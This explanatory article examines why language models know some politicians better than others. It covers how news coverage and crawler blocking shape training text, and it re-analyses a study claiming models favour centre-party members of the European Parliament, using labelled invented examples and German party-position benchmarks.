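# Political bias in language models: uneven knowledge of politicians and the pull towards centre parties

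## What it means for a model to know a politician, and what counts as the centre

A language model is politically biased when it systematically treats some politicians, parties or opinions differently from others. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Much of the research on political bias concerns opinions, and many studies have found that models give progressive answers, somewhat left of centre, when they aren't asked to play a role. Models' knowledge of politicians is also uneven. A model can produce pages about a head of government but nothing reliable about an ordinary member of parliament. This is a problem when researchers use the model to simulate a whole parliament, or when a voter asks a chatbot about a minor candidate.

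### Training and stored knowledge

Leena Varik, an invented legislator, is a first-term member of the European Parliament from Estonia who sits with the liberal group Renew Europe. Few people outside Estonia have heard of her. The web has a profile of her on the Parliament's site, a short encyclopedia entry and some local news stories.

Developers build a language model in stages, and pretraining is the first and largest. They collect a huge corpus of text and have the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability p to the token that follows in the text, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −ln p. It then adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to lower the average penalty.

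A model learns about Varik by predicting the text that mentions her. Suppose the corpus contains a sentence that begins "Leena Varik, who sits with" and continues with the name of her group, Renew. A model that gave each of the Parliament's seven groups an equal chance would incur a penalty of ln 7, about 1.95, but the penalty would fall to about 0.11 if it gave Renew a 90% chance. Training therefore adjusts the parameters to link her name with her group, though a handful of sentences in a corpus of trillions of tokens have only a weak effect. Her coverage is the amount of text about her in the training data. The model's stored knowledge of her is what it can produce from training alone, without help from the prompt or a web search.

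A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions and on preferences between answers until it behaves like an assistant. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, so most of what a model has stored about somebody like Varik will come from pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the model uses that information, such as whether it guesses her party or declines to answer. Most studies of political behaviour test post-trained models. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models play individual members of the Parliament. All four of their main models have "Instruct" in their names, the usual label for a post-trained model.

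### Knowledge, simulation accuracy and stance

A test of knowledge is simple in principle: give the model Varik's name and see whether it produces the right party or group.

Measuring simulation accuracy requires a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a particular person. The researcher tells the model to be Varik, describes a bill, asks for a vote and compares the answer with her actual vote. Her actual vote comes from a roll-call vote, in which the Parliament records each member's choice by name. A name-only prompt identifies her only as "Leena Varik", so the model must rely on its stored knowledge of her. If the prompt also gives her party, the model can do well even if it has stored nothing about her.

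Stance is the model's own consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy. Researchers measure it from default answers, which a model gives when it isn't assigned a persona. Many use a voting advice application, an online questionnaire such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat that matches a voter's answers on policy statements to the positions of parties or candidates. They enter the model's answers and see which party's positions are closest.

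A model can be uneven across politicians on one of these measures but not on the others. Suppose ten bills come to a vote. Varik votes FOR nine of them, and Bruno Salvi, an equally obscure member of a far-right group who is also invented, votes FOR three. A model with no stored knowledge of either answers FOR under every persona, so it is right nine times for Varik and three times for Salvi. This accuracy gap doesn't come from any difference in what the model knows about them.

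Now suppose a different model was trained on many Italian newspapers, so it can recount Salvi's career but knows nothing about Varik. Its knowledge is skewed towards the far right. Researchers might still find the two members equally easy to simulate if the prompt gives each member's party and that party's position on the bill. The model's default answers might also favour neither side.

Published work does not always distinguish between a model's knowledge of politicians, its accuracy in simulating their votes, and its own political leaning. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the topic of a debate and the text of one member's speech, and asked them to vote as that member. The basic prompt did not name the member. Predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups, which the researchers took as evidence of a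 "left–centrist bias" in the models. But they had measured simulation accuracy. A model that reads a speech needs no stored knowledge of the speaker, and a gap in accuracy does not show how the model itself would vote. Kreutner and colleagues measured all three in separate experiments. They tested whether models could identify a politician's group from the name alone, compared simulated votes with real ones, and asked the models to vote simply as "a helpful assistant".

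### The European Parliament in early 2024

Voters in the 27 European Union countries elect the European Parliament every five years. Baraník (2024), in *Rules on political groups in the European Parliament [Policy Podcast]*, explains that its members sit by political affiliation, not nationality. A political group is an alliance of national parties and needs at least 23 members from at least a quarter of the member states, currently seven. Members who join no group are "non-attached". Varik would have two affiliations, an Estonian party and a European group, which can disagree on how she should vote.

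The European Parliament had seven political groups in early 2024. The table lists them from left to right in the order that Kreutner and colleagues use, though they note that it does not hold on every issue. The labels come from Yang and colleagues. The January seat numbers come from *How does the European Parliament work?* (2024), an infographic by the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank. The last column gives the official count for the outgoing Parliament at the end of its term, from the Parliament's results page, *Seats by political group and country*.

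| Group | Full name | Label | Seats, January 2024 | Seats, end of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | The Left | Far-Left | 37 | 37 |
| S&D | Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats | Center-Left | 141 | 138 |
| Greens/EFA | Greens/European Free Alliance | Left | 70 | 70 |
| Renew | Renew Europe | Center / Liberal | 101 | 98 |
| EPP | European People's Party | Center-Right | 178 | 179 |
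| ECR | European Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 67 | 69 |
| ID | Identity and Democracy | Far-Right | 60 | 49 |
| NI | Non-attached members | Mixed / Variable | 49 | 63 |

Of the seven groups, ID differs most between the two counts. It broke with the German party AfD in May 2024, shortly before the European election, and the official count shows no German members left in it. After the election, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Size of political groups in the European Parliament* (2024), dated 18 July, no longer lists ID and includes two new groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. Studies that use votes from both before and after the summer of 2024 therefore cover different sets of groups.

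No group has ever been close to governing alone in this Parliament. Until 2019 the EPP and S&D together had a majority and passed most laws. In January 2024 they held 319 of 703 occupied seats (about 45%) and needed Renew for a majority, which brought the total to 420 (60%). The Jacques Delors Institute calls this trio the "grand coalition" and estimates that other majorities form in about a quarter of cases.

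Bernard and Corlin (2024) report in *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* that the three groups signed a coalition agreement in January 2022 and between them chaired 16 of the 20 committees, partly to keep groups they considered radical out of responsible posts. The Greens, who chaired two committees, were outside the coalition but voted with it on climate laws. The coalition split when the EPP's president, Manfred Weber, joined ECR and ID in trying to block a nature restoration law. The attempt failed by 324 votes to 312 because many of Weber's own members refused to support it.

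That episode shows that members can vote against the group line, the position taken by the majority of their group on a vote. How well the line predicts members' votes varies considerably between groups. Bernard and Corlin report an index of agreement for each group over the whole term: 91% for the Greens, 87% for S&D, 84% for Renew, 83% for the EPP, 81% for The Left, 75% for ECR and 60% for ID. So a model that has correctly stored every member's group would still tend to predict a Green's votes more accurately than an ID member's.

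### Three meanings of "centre"

People who write about the Parliament use "centre" in at least three ways.

One meaning of "centre" is the middle of a left-right scale. These scales often rest on expert surveys, in which political scientists score each party and the organisers average the scores. Yang and colleagues took their labels from two expert-coded sources, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey and the ParlGov database. They label only Renew "center", with S&D one step to the left and the EPP one step to the right. The Congressional Research Service's *The June 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), a briefing for the United States Congress, gives the three groups the same labels.

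The Greens are harder to place. Yang and colleagues label them "Left", further left than S&D, whereas Kreutner and colleagues put them between S&D and Renew, one step from the midpoint. Both orderings are defensible, because a party's position depends on whether one considers economic policy, the environment or European integration.

"Centre" can also mean the large parties that usually govern. In the European Parliament these are the EPP, S&D and Renew, which form majorities together however far apart they are on a scale. This usage also varies. *Suport previst als partits del bloc central* (2024), a country-by-country forecast for the 2024 election by the think tank CIDOB, counts the Greens in the "central bloc" as well.

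"The centre" can also mean the groups that a particular study calls centrist. Kreutner and colleagues use the word for S&D, Renew and the Greens when they describe how simulated members react to altered speeches. They leave out the EPP, the biggest group in the Parliament and the senior partner in its usual majority. Elsewhere in the paper they call the same three groups "center-left and progressive", and an appendix groups Renew with the EPP as "center-right". These labels are shorthand, and the paper's main results do not depend on them, but including the Greens matters a great deal when the question is which politicians a model knows.

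The centre's share of European Parliament seats in January 2024 varies almost fivefold depending on how the centre is defined. Renew alone held 14%. The three groups that Kreutner and colleagues call centrist held 44%, the governing trio 60% and CIDOB's four-group bloc 70%. The same evidence can therefore support a claim about "the centre" under one definition and contradict it under another.

### The claim about centre parties

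The claim that models know centre politicians best comes from an appendix to the paper by Kreutner and colleagues. They gave Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, only members' names and had it write out its reasoning before each vote. The correct group appeared in that reasoning at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to a group. Breaking this result down by group, they write that the pretraining data seem to contain information on many politicians but that "the distribution is biased towards center parties".

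Kreutner and colleagues do not define "center parties" at that point. Their sentence also combines a claim about the model's stored knowledge with one about the coverage of its training text. It says that the model recognises politicians from centre parties more often than others, and that this is due to the text it learned from. They could observe the model's reasoning directly but had no access to its training data, so the claim about coverage is an inference from what the model wrote.

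## How mentions in training text become knowledge of a politician

Kreutner and colleagues could not inspect their models' training data, but other researchers have counted how often politicians appear in the kinds of text that developers collect and measured how recall improves with repetition. Their findings give some reasons to expect a skew towards the centre and some to expect the opposite.

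### Who gets written about

Some of the most detailed counts come from France. For *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding*, Dufraisse, Popescu and colleagues (2024) collected about 457,000 articles that more than 280 French outlets published between January 2016 and December 2022. They used software to find the names of people in each article and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that also records politicians' parties. They then placed the parties on a left-right scale using ParlGov, one of the two expert-coded sources that Yang and colleagues used to label the European groups.

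| Orientation | Mentions of French politicians | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 30,500 | 9% |
| Centre left | 56,400 | 17% |
| Centre | 113,300 | 34% |
| Centre right | 87,300 | 26% |
| Radical right | 45,800 | 14% |

On these totals the French press favours the centre, but only because of Emmanuel Macron. He has 49,552 mentions, more than twice as many as anyone else in the corpus, and accounts for about 44% of mentions in the centre category, which includes his governing party. Without him, the category would fall to about 64,000 mentions, well below the centre right. The president's name would appear constantly in the training text of a model trained on these articles, but the model would learn very little from it about an ordinary member of his party.

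The ten most-mentioned politicians are all French or foreign presidents or presidential candidates. Among the French candidates, those with more mentions did not always do better in elections. Éric Zemmour of the far right has 21,201 mentions and Valérie Pécresse of the centre right has 15,055, yet both did worse in the 2022 election than Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the radical left (12,223) and Marine Le Pen of the far right (6,639). The matching step may explain some of the gap between Zemmour and Le Pen. It discarded about a million of the 2.27 million mentions of people because the match was too uncertain, and a surname shared by a political family, like Le Pen, may be harder to match.

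Journalists usually prefer to cover politicians in government, according to research cited in *Unveiling Affective Polarization Trends in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025). *Wikipedia* (2020), a paper on predicting US congressional elections from page views, cites evidence that incumbents get more coverage than challengers. In the European Parliament, this preference should bring more coverage to the EPP, S&D and Renew, which chaired most of the committees in the last term.

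Journalists also like conflict, which helps politicians far from the centre get coverage. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises academic work for reporters, describes a 2017 study by Michael Wagner and Mike Gruszczynski of how *The New York Times* covered the US Congress over two decades. The newspaper gave the most extreme members of the House of Representatives more than three times as much coverage as moderates, and far-right Republicans generally got more than far-left Democrats. According to the summary, the most extreme senators got more than twice as much coverage as moderates, but Wagner and Gruszczynski write in their abstract that extremity was generally unrelated to a senator's chance of coverage.

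Television favours the same House members. Joshua Darr, Jeremy Padgett and Johanna Dunaway divided House members into five equal groups by ideology and counted who spoke on six networks between 2005 and 2013 (*46,218 news transcripts show ideologically extreme politicians get more airtime*, Nieman Lab, 2021). The groups at the two ends of the spectrum got the most airtime. The Hill's *‘Hyper-partisan’ politicians get four times the news coverage of bipartisan colleagues* covers a smaller study from late 2022, which compared the seven most partisan members of Congress with the seven most bipartisan. Most members fall between those two sets, so the fourfold gap overstates the usual difference.

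European evidence points the same way as the American results, even though a radical member of the European Parliament may come from a small national party that few reporters follow, while a radical member of Congress belongs to one of two large parties. In *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right*, Damião, Franco and colleagues (2026) gathered 21,528 articles from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal in the two months before the 2024 European election, and counted the parties and politicians named in headlines and web addresses. After weighting the countries by their seats, they found that the radical right got more attention than its past results, its polls or its eventual result would predict. The mainstream right, which in their scheme covers Christian democrats, conservatives and liberals, fell furthest below the attention those measures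 would predict.

Poland was the exception, with the radical right receiving 45% of mentions, slightly less than its electoral strength would predict. In Ireland, the radical right is marginal, but it appeared in over a third of the articles that named anyone because the researchers also counted foreign parties such as Germany's AfD. A model learns little about who the AfD's ordinary members are from a headline about the party.

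Centre parties therefore get coverage by holding office and parties at the extremes get it through conflict, but in both cases it goes mostly to prominent politicians. This matters for the claim about centre parties because Kreutner and colleagues counted the members that a model recognised. A group with one very famous member and fifty obscure ones could dominate the news and still have few members recognised.

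Wikipedia and parliamentary records give more room to obscure members. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) traced some 42,000 editors of pages about British members of parliament and found that they specialise, with some working mainly on Conservative politicians and others on Labour ones. A party with more devoted editors could end up with fuller pages, but the specialisation doesn't show which party that is. Other research on encyclopedias concerns slant and doesn't show whose entries are longer. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes a finding that the news sources cited on Wikipedia lean liberal, and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, places American politicians further apart than Wikipedia does.

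The European Parliament's roll-call records should cover politicians more evenly than any other source, because they list every member who voted, sorted by political group. Varik's name would appear near "Renew" hundreds of times. However, these lists may be missing from a model's training text, because developers usually remove duplicates and boilerplate from web pages and may remove long columns of names in the process.

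### Which news reaches the training data

AI companies gather web pages with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the largest AI companies generally follow these requests.

Centrist outlets make this request far more often than partisan ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0% blocked GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The pattern also held among about 15,000 websites classified by the politics of the people who shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared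 with about 7% of those at either extreme.

Reliable outlets are also more likely to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar gap among 9,611 publishers, 47% compared with 8%, and that publishers at the ideological extremes are relatively more accessible. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) examined the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, which are separate from training crawlers, and found that the outlets blocking them are mostly large, reliable and centrist or left of centre.

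Individual outlets do not always fit the pattern. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, lists the right-leaning *Telegraph* among the large news sites that block all 11 AI crawlers checked. Politico and *The Independent* allow all of them, as do Fox News and GB News. Some publishers block most AI companies but give one access under a licence, so blocking crawlers doesn't always keep an outlet's text out of training.

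The blocking of crawlers could shift training text away from the centre. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from strongly partisan sites in FineWeb, a public training corpus of English web pages, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. When they used the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the rise was larger, from about 38% to 47%. They do not claim that blocking caused it. Any effect on older models would be limited, because blocking spread only after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would respect robots.txt. In September 2022, balanced and partisan sites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, the archive from which FineWeb derives, at nearly the same low rate.

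An outlet's politics also poorly predicts which politicians it writes about. In the European election coverage that Damião and colleagues studied, the radical right received 45% of the mentions in *The Guardian* and 35% of those in *Der Spiegel*, both traditionally centre-left. If such outlets withdrew their articles from training corpora, models would lose text about radical politicians as well as mainstream ones.

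### From repetition to recall

Research on how often a model must see a fact usually starts from two 2023 papers. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question correlates strongly with the number of training documents that contain the relevant entity, such as a person or place. Mallen and colleagues found that the knowledge models store in their parameters is reliable only for popular entities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that in the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98).

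Counting relevant documents is hard because a search for "Macron" misses sentences that refer to "the president" or "he", and a search for a common surname finds the wrong people. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by first marking about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. They then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters only on this text, so they could look up which passages about an entity a model had seen, and when.

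PopQA is a set of questions that each link a subject to an answer, such as a country to its capital. The models answered 66% of the questions correctly when subject and answer often occurred together in the training text, but only 7.4% over the whole set, which consists mostly of questions about rare facts. The number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number containing either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, the standard measure of popularity.

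A politician's total mentions can therefore be a poor guide to what a model knows about them. Suppose a thousand articles quote Leena Varik on fishing quotas, but none names her political group. A model could learn a lot about her views on quotas and still be unable to place her in Renew. A much less famous colleague whose name always appears beside "EPP" would be easier to place.

Even the number of joint mentions does not fully determine which facts a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues tested one of their billion-parameter models at regular intervals during training. It recalled frequent facts better overall, but it also forgot roughly 5% of the facts in the most frequent class (over a thousand joint mentions) and learned roughly 8% of those with ten or fewer. The timing also varied with the kind of fact, with the biggest gains on questions about religion coming earlier than those on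 questions about countries.

A model may also learn less about a politician from text that calls her "the minister" or "she" than from text that repeats her name. Among facts with over a thousand joint mentions, the ones the model got right had a noticeably higher share of passages that named both entities outright. The study did not vary the wording to test its effect, so something else about the passages could explain the difference.

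Strong associations are also harder to override. When the researchers stated a false fact in the prompt and then asked about it, the model was more likely to repeat it if the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together in training. Stating a politician's party in the prompt should work similarly. It can easily supply missing information about an obscure politician, but older associations may interfere when a famous one has just changed parties.

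Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. For 16 models from four families, the score q roughly followed

q = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters (in billions, to judge by the fitted values), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. S stands in for how much the training data contain about the topic, which the researchers could not observe. A tenfold drop in S takes 0.46 off the sum in brackets. A model with about twice as many parameters makes up the loss, since 1.48 × log₁₀ 2 is about 0.45.

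One explanation for why a model recalls some facts and not others is interference. A model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions to hold them, so the stored facts overlap. It can recall a fact once that fact's signal is stronger than the interference from the others. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less overlap. Other research reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that well-known facts can suppress less-known ones, so a model could have trouble recalling facts about a backbencher who shares a surname with a president.

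Larger models score higher, but even they do much worse on topics with few works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 30 times as many parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention.

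The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size but different training differed by up to 0.23. Its constants should not be applied to members of parliament, because it comes from English-language academic references, but the general pattern is still informative for the name-only test. Llama 3.1 8B correctly recalled papers with a median of 2,419 citations, while the median for the version with 405 billion parameters was 806. Kreutner and colleagues ran their test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which probably recognised only the better-known members. A larger model would probably recognise more.

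### What a model does when it knows little

A model that has stored almost nothing about a politician will usually still answer questions about them, unless post-training has taught it to decline. When it answers, it has to rely on something other than stored information about that politician.

Small models often fall back on whatever is common in their training text. When Smith and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B for references, it gave only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

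A name can also influence a model's answer when the model knows nothing about the person. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. The answers changed with the name, but they varied less when the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Some of the earlier variation therefore probably came from what the models associated with the real politicians. The remaining variation could come from cues in the invented names, such as gender or nationality, or from unstable answers.

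A model that has never seen Varik's name could use cues of this kind, since the name sounds Estonian or Finnish. If most of the politicians it has learned about from those countries are liberals, it may correctly guess Renew, and a test of stored knowledge would count the guess as a success. The same guess would be wrong for an equally obscure Estonian on the far right. Without a useful cue, the model may rely on a general expectation of what politicians are like, which is probably close to the mainstream.

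A simple calculation shows what this does to accuracy. It is an illustration, not a law fitted to real models. Put politicians on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), and suppose the model's estimate of a politician's position is

estimate = w × true position + (1 − w) × default, with w = n/(n + 50)

where n is the number of informative mentions in the training text and the default is the position the model assumes for a stranger. With no mentions, the estimate equals the default. With 50, it lies halfway between the default and the truth. The number 50 is arbitrary, and a larger model might need fewer mentions. The table uses a default of 0.

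| Politician | True position | Mentions | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known radical | −0.9 | 500 | −0.82 | 0.08 |
| Unknown radical | −0.9 | 10 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Well-known centrist | −0.1 | 500 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Unknown centrist | −0.1 | 10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The model has equally little information about the two unknown politicians, but it places the centrist nearly correctly and the radical far from their true position. For a politician with n mentions, the error is 50/(n + 50) times the distance between their true position and the default. The radical is nine times as far from the default as the centrist, so with the same number of mentions, the radical's error is nine times as large. The radical would need 490 mentions for the model to place them as accurately as a centrist with ten.

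A model can therefore appear to have more information about centre politicians even if its training data cover every group equally. With equal coverage, its estimates are most accurate for the politicians closest to the default, which need not be the exact centre. If the default were −0.3, somewhat left of centre, and each politician had ten mentions, the estimate for a far-right politician at +0.9 would be off by 1.0, and the estimate for a far-left politician at −0.9 would be off by 0.5.

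In a simulated vote, the default may be FOR, as in the earlier example of Varik and Salvi. Kreutner and colleagues' voting experiments can test whether real models behave this way.

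## Which politicians a model knows, party by party

The claim that models know centre politicians best is a by-product of an experiment by Kreutner and colleagues on which personal details help a model predict votes. They started with a prompt in which the only personal detail was the politician's name. The prompt also gave Llama3-8B the speeches on each proposal, with placeholders replacing the names of politicians, parties and groups so that the model could not simply copy a group's name into its reasoning.

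### Seven percentages

For each group, the paper gives the percentage of members whose group the model mentioned in its reasoning at least once. Overall, the model did this for 150 of 653 members. The paper doesn't give the counts for each group, so those below are inferred from the percentages. They are whole numbers that reproduce all seven percentages and add up to 150. The group sizes add up to 654 rather than 653, so one of them is probably off by one.

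| Group | Members | Group mentioned at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (The Left) | 38 | 9 | 23.7% |
| S&D | 140 | 29 | 20.7% |
| Greens/EFA | 71 | 39 | 54.9% |
| Renew | 100 | 16 | 16.0% |
| EPP | 180 | 46 | 25.6% |
| ECR | 67 | 6 | 9.0% |
| ID | 58 | 5 | 8.6% |

The Greens have by far the highest share, and the two groups furthest to the right have the lowest. These figures do not rise towards the middle of the scale, since Renew, the only group that expert surveys label simply "centre", has a lower share than The Left.

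The counts make it possible to test the claim under each meaning of "centre".

| Groups counted as the centre | Share inside the centre | Share among all other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 16% (16 of 100) | 24% (134 of 554) |
| S&D, Renew, EPP | 22% (91 of 420) | 25% (59 of 234) |
| S&D, Renew, Greens | 27% (84 of 311) | 19% (66 of 343) |
| S&D, Renew | 19% (45 of 240) | 25% (105 of 414) |
| S&D, Renew, EPP, Greens | 26% (130 of 491) | 12% (20 of 163) |

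The centre comes out ahead only when it includes the Greens. Kreutner and colleagues include them among the "centrist groups" elsewhere in the paper, and by that definition their sentence is correct. But 39 of the 84 members behind the result are Greens. If the Greens are left out entirely, S&D and Renew score 19%, the same as the remaining four groups.

A more generous reading of the claim leaves out the Greens and compares the three governing groups with the three groups at the edges of the chamber. The model mentioned the group of 22% of members in the governing groups and 12% of those at the edges. This gap comes entirely from the right. The rate was 9% for ECR and ID together (11 of 125 members) but 24% for The Left, slightly higher than for the governing groups. At the governing groups' rate, the count for ECR and ID would have been about 27.

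The difference between The Left and Renew is much less certain. With three fewer members, The Left would drop to 6 of 38, or 15.8%, about level with Renew. So the test gives no good evidence that the model knows either the far left or the liberals better than the other. A few members either way would not explain the low figures for the radical right or the high figure for the Greens.

The radical right's low score is compatible with its heavy press coverage, which goes mostly to party leaders.

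### What a mention measures

Kreutner and colleagues describe the test as evidence that the model "has knowledge about MEPs to some extent", but their count measures that knowledge only roughly.

The model had many chances to mention each member's group. The dataset has 27,770 votes by 710 politicians, or about 39 each, and the researchers normally collected three answers per vote. That makes about 117 answers per member, and a single mention of the right group was enough. Only 0.73% of all name-only answers mentioned the right group.

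Suppose a model knows nothing, but happens to mention the right group in a fraction q of its answers. The chance that it does so at least once in 117 answers is

1 − (1 − q)^117

For q = 0.002, or one answer in 500, this is 21%, so a model could come close to the actual overall result of 23% through rare lucky guesses.

The same formula also suggests that the model was doing more than guessing at random. If the 0.73% of answers with a correct mention had been spread evenly over the members, about 58% of members would have had at least one. The real figure was much lower, so the correct mentions must have been concentrated on certain members. This could be because the model recognised some members and not others, or because it habitually mentioned one particular group, in which case its lucky guesses would all fall on that group's members.

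The test cannot separate these explanations because the researchers searched only for each member's actual group and did not count how often the model named a wrong one. This matters most for the Greens, because the Parliament's environment committee initiated 16 of the 47 proposals, including laws on packaging, methane and nature restoration. A model with no information about a member might well write "as a member of the Greens" when arguing for such a law. The test would count that as a success if the member was a Green, but would not record it as an error if the member was a Socialist.

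The search terms also favoured some groups. They included "Green Party" for the Greens, "People's Party" and "Christian Democrats" for the EPP, and "the Left" for The Left, all of which also fit national parties. An answer that identified a member only as belonging to the German Greens would still count as a match. Such an answer shows real knowledge about the politician, but the other groups mostly didn't get the same credit. The terms for S&D did not include "Socialist Party" or "social democrat", those for Renew did not include "liberal", and none of those for ID would match "National Rally" or "Lega". The three groups with the broadest terms also have the highest percentages.

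Renew and ID both took their current names in 2019, so there was less text linking members to those names when the model was trained. The researchers allowed for this by including Renew's old name, ALDE, but they did not include ID's predecessor, Europe of Nations and Freedom.

Finally, a model can leave out a member's group even when it has that information. When the researchers put the group in the prompt next to the name, only 49% of the model's answers mentioned it. When they added the member's country instead, mentions of the group fell from 0.73% to 0.15%, while mentions of the country rose from 3% to 61%. Adding the country doesn't remove the model's information about the group, so mentions of the group probably fell because the model wrote about the country instead ("as a representative of Portugal").

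All of this comes from one small model, and the order of the groups could be different in a larger one.

A proper test would give a model each member's name and ask it directly to choose one of the seven groups or answer "I don't know". For each group, the researcher would then calculate the shares of its members and of all other members that the model assigns to it. The difference between these shares is a better measure of knowledge than the first share alone. If a model assigned 39 of the 71 Greens to the Greens but also assigned 320 of the other 583 members to them, both shares would be 55% and the difference would be zero.

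The test should also include invented people. If a model puts the invented Leena Varik in Renew as often as it does real Estonian liberals, it is only guessing. Comparing members with similar careers would also help, since a group full of former ministers will be easier to recognise than one full of newcomers. The test would be easy to run on several models, as it needs about 650 short questions per model instead of tens of thousands of simulated votes.

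### Party positions in Germany

Researchers have tested models' knowledge of parties more thoroughly than their knowledge of individual politicians. The two differ, because a model can describe a party's positions accurately without being able to identify any of its backbenchers. The party tests are still useful here because parties publish their positions, so there is a clear right answer.

The largest test comes from Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on 4,788 positions, taken from the official answers that 64 parties gave to the Wahl-O-Mat before the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. They gave the models a policy statement, a party and an election year, and asked whether the party agreed, disagreed or was neutral.

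The two best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, got 67.1% right. Parties agreed with 47.5% of the statements, so a model could score 47.5% by always answering "agree". *MÖVE* (2026), the longer account of the benchmark, shows that many small models scored lower than that. European models had no visible advantage on German politics. The median was 31.2% for small European models, which is worse than random guessing among the three answers, and about 59% for medium-sized and large ones.

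Dalerci and colleagues break down their results by the model's developer, region and size, but not by party, although their data are well suited to showing which parties models know. Fewer than ten of the 64 parties won seats in any of the four elections, so most of the test is about parties that few Germans could describe. If, for example, a fifth of the positions belonged to well-known parties and a model got 90% of those right, an overall score of 67% would mean that it got only 61% of the rest right.

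An older study, *Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024), does compare parties. It tested whether Llama Chat, a model from Meta, could predict parties' official positions from their names alone. The model showed substantial knowledge in most cases but did poorly on parties affiliated with the EPP. Adding the parties' own justifications raised accuracy by about 5% on average and by close to 10% for S&D and the Greens. The weak results for the EPP are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for centre parties, at least if the centre includes the EPP, the biggest group in the Parliament.

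The most detailed comparison, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), covers only four parties: Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and the AfD (far right). The researchers turned 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election into questions about these parties. For each party's position on a statement, they asked directly whether it was true that the party was in favour and whether it was true that it was not. They asked each question three times, so a model could get between zero and six answers right per position.

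GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly, Mistral-7B 61.6% and Llama-3-8B 51.4%. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model in the name-only test, did about as well as random guessing on questions about some of the best-known parties in Europe. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B were much better when the right answer was yes. GPT-4o got 89.5% of those questions right, compared with 63.6% when the right answer was no, so a test of only true statements would have overstated its knowledge.

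The researchers then asked questions with a false claim built in, such as whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. A good answer would point out that the party doesn't want this. The next table shows how often GPT-4o rejected the false claim, and the share of these questions for which it had earlier got all six direct answers right, which Lachenmaier and colleagues call a strong correct belief. They don't report that share by party, but their other percentages are precise enough to work out the underlying question counts.

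| Party | All six direct answers right | False claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 49% (108 of 222) | 39.9% |
| SPD | 31% (66 of 216) | 26.0% |
| CDU/CSU | 26% (54 of 207) | 26.1% |
| AfD | 69% (144 of 210) | 60.5% |

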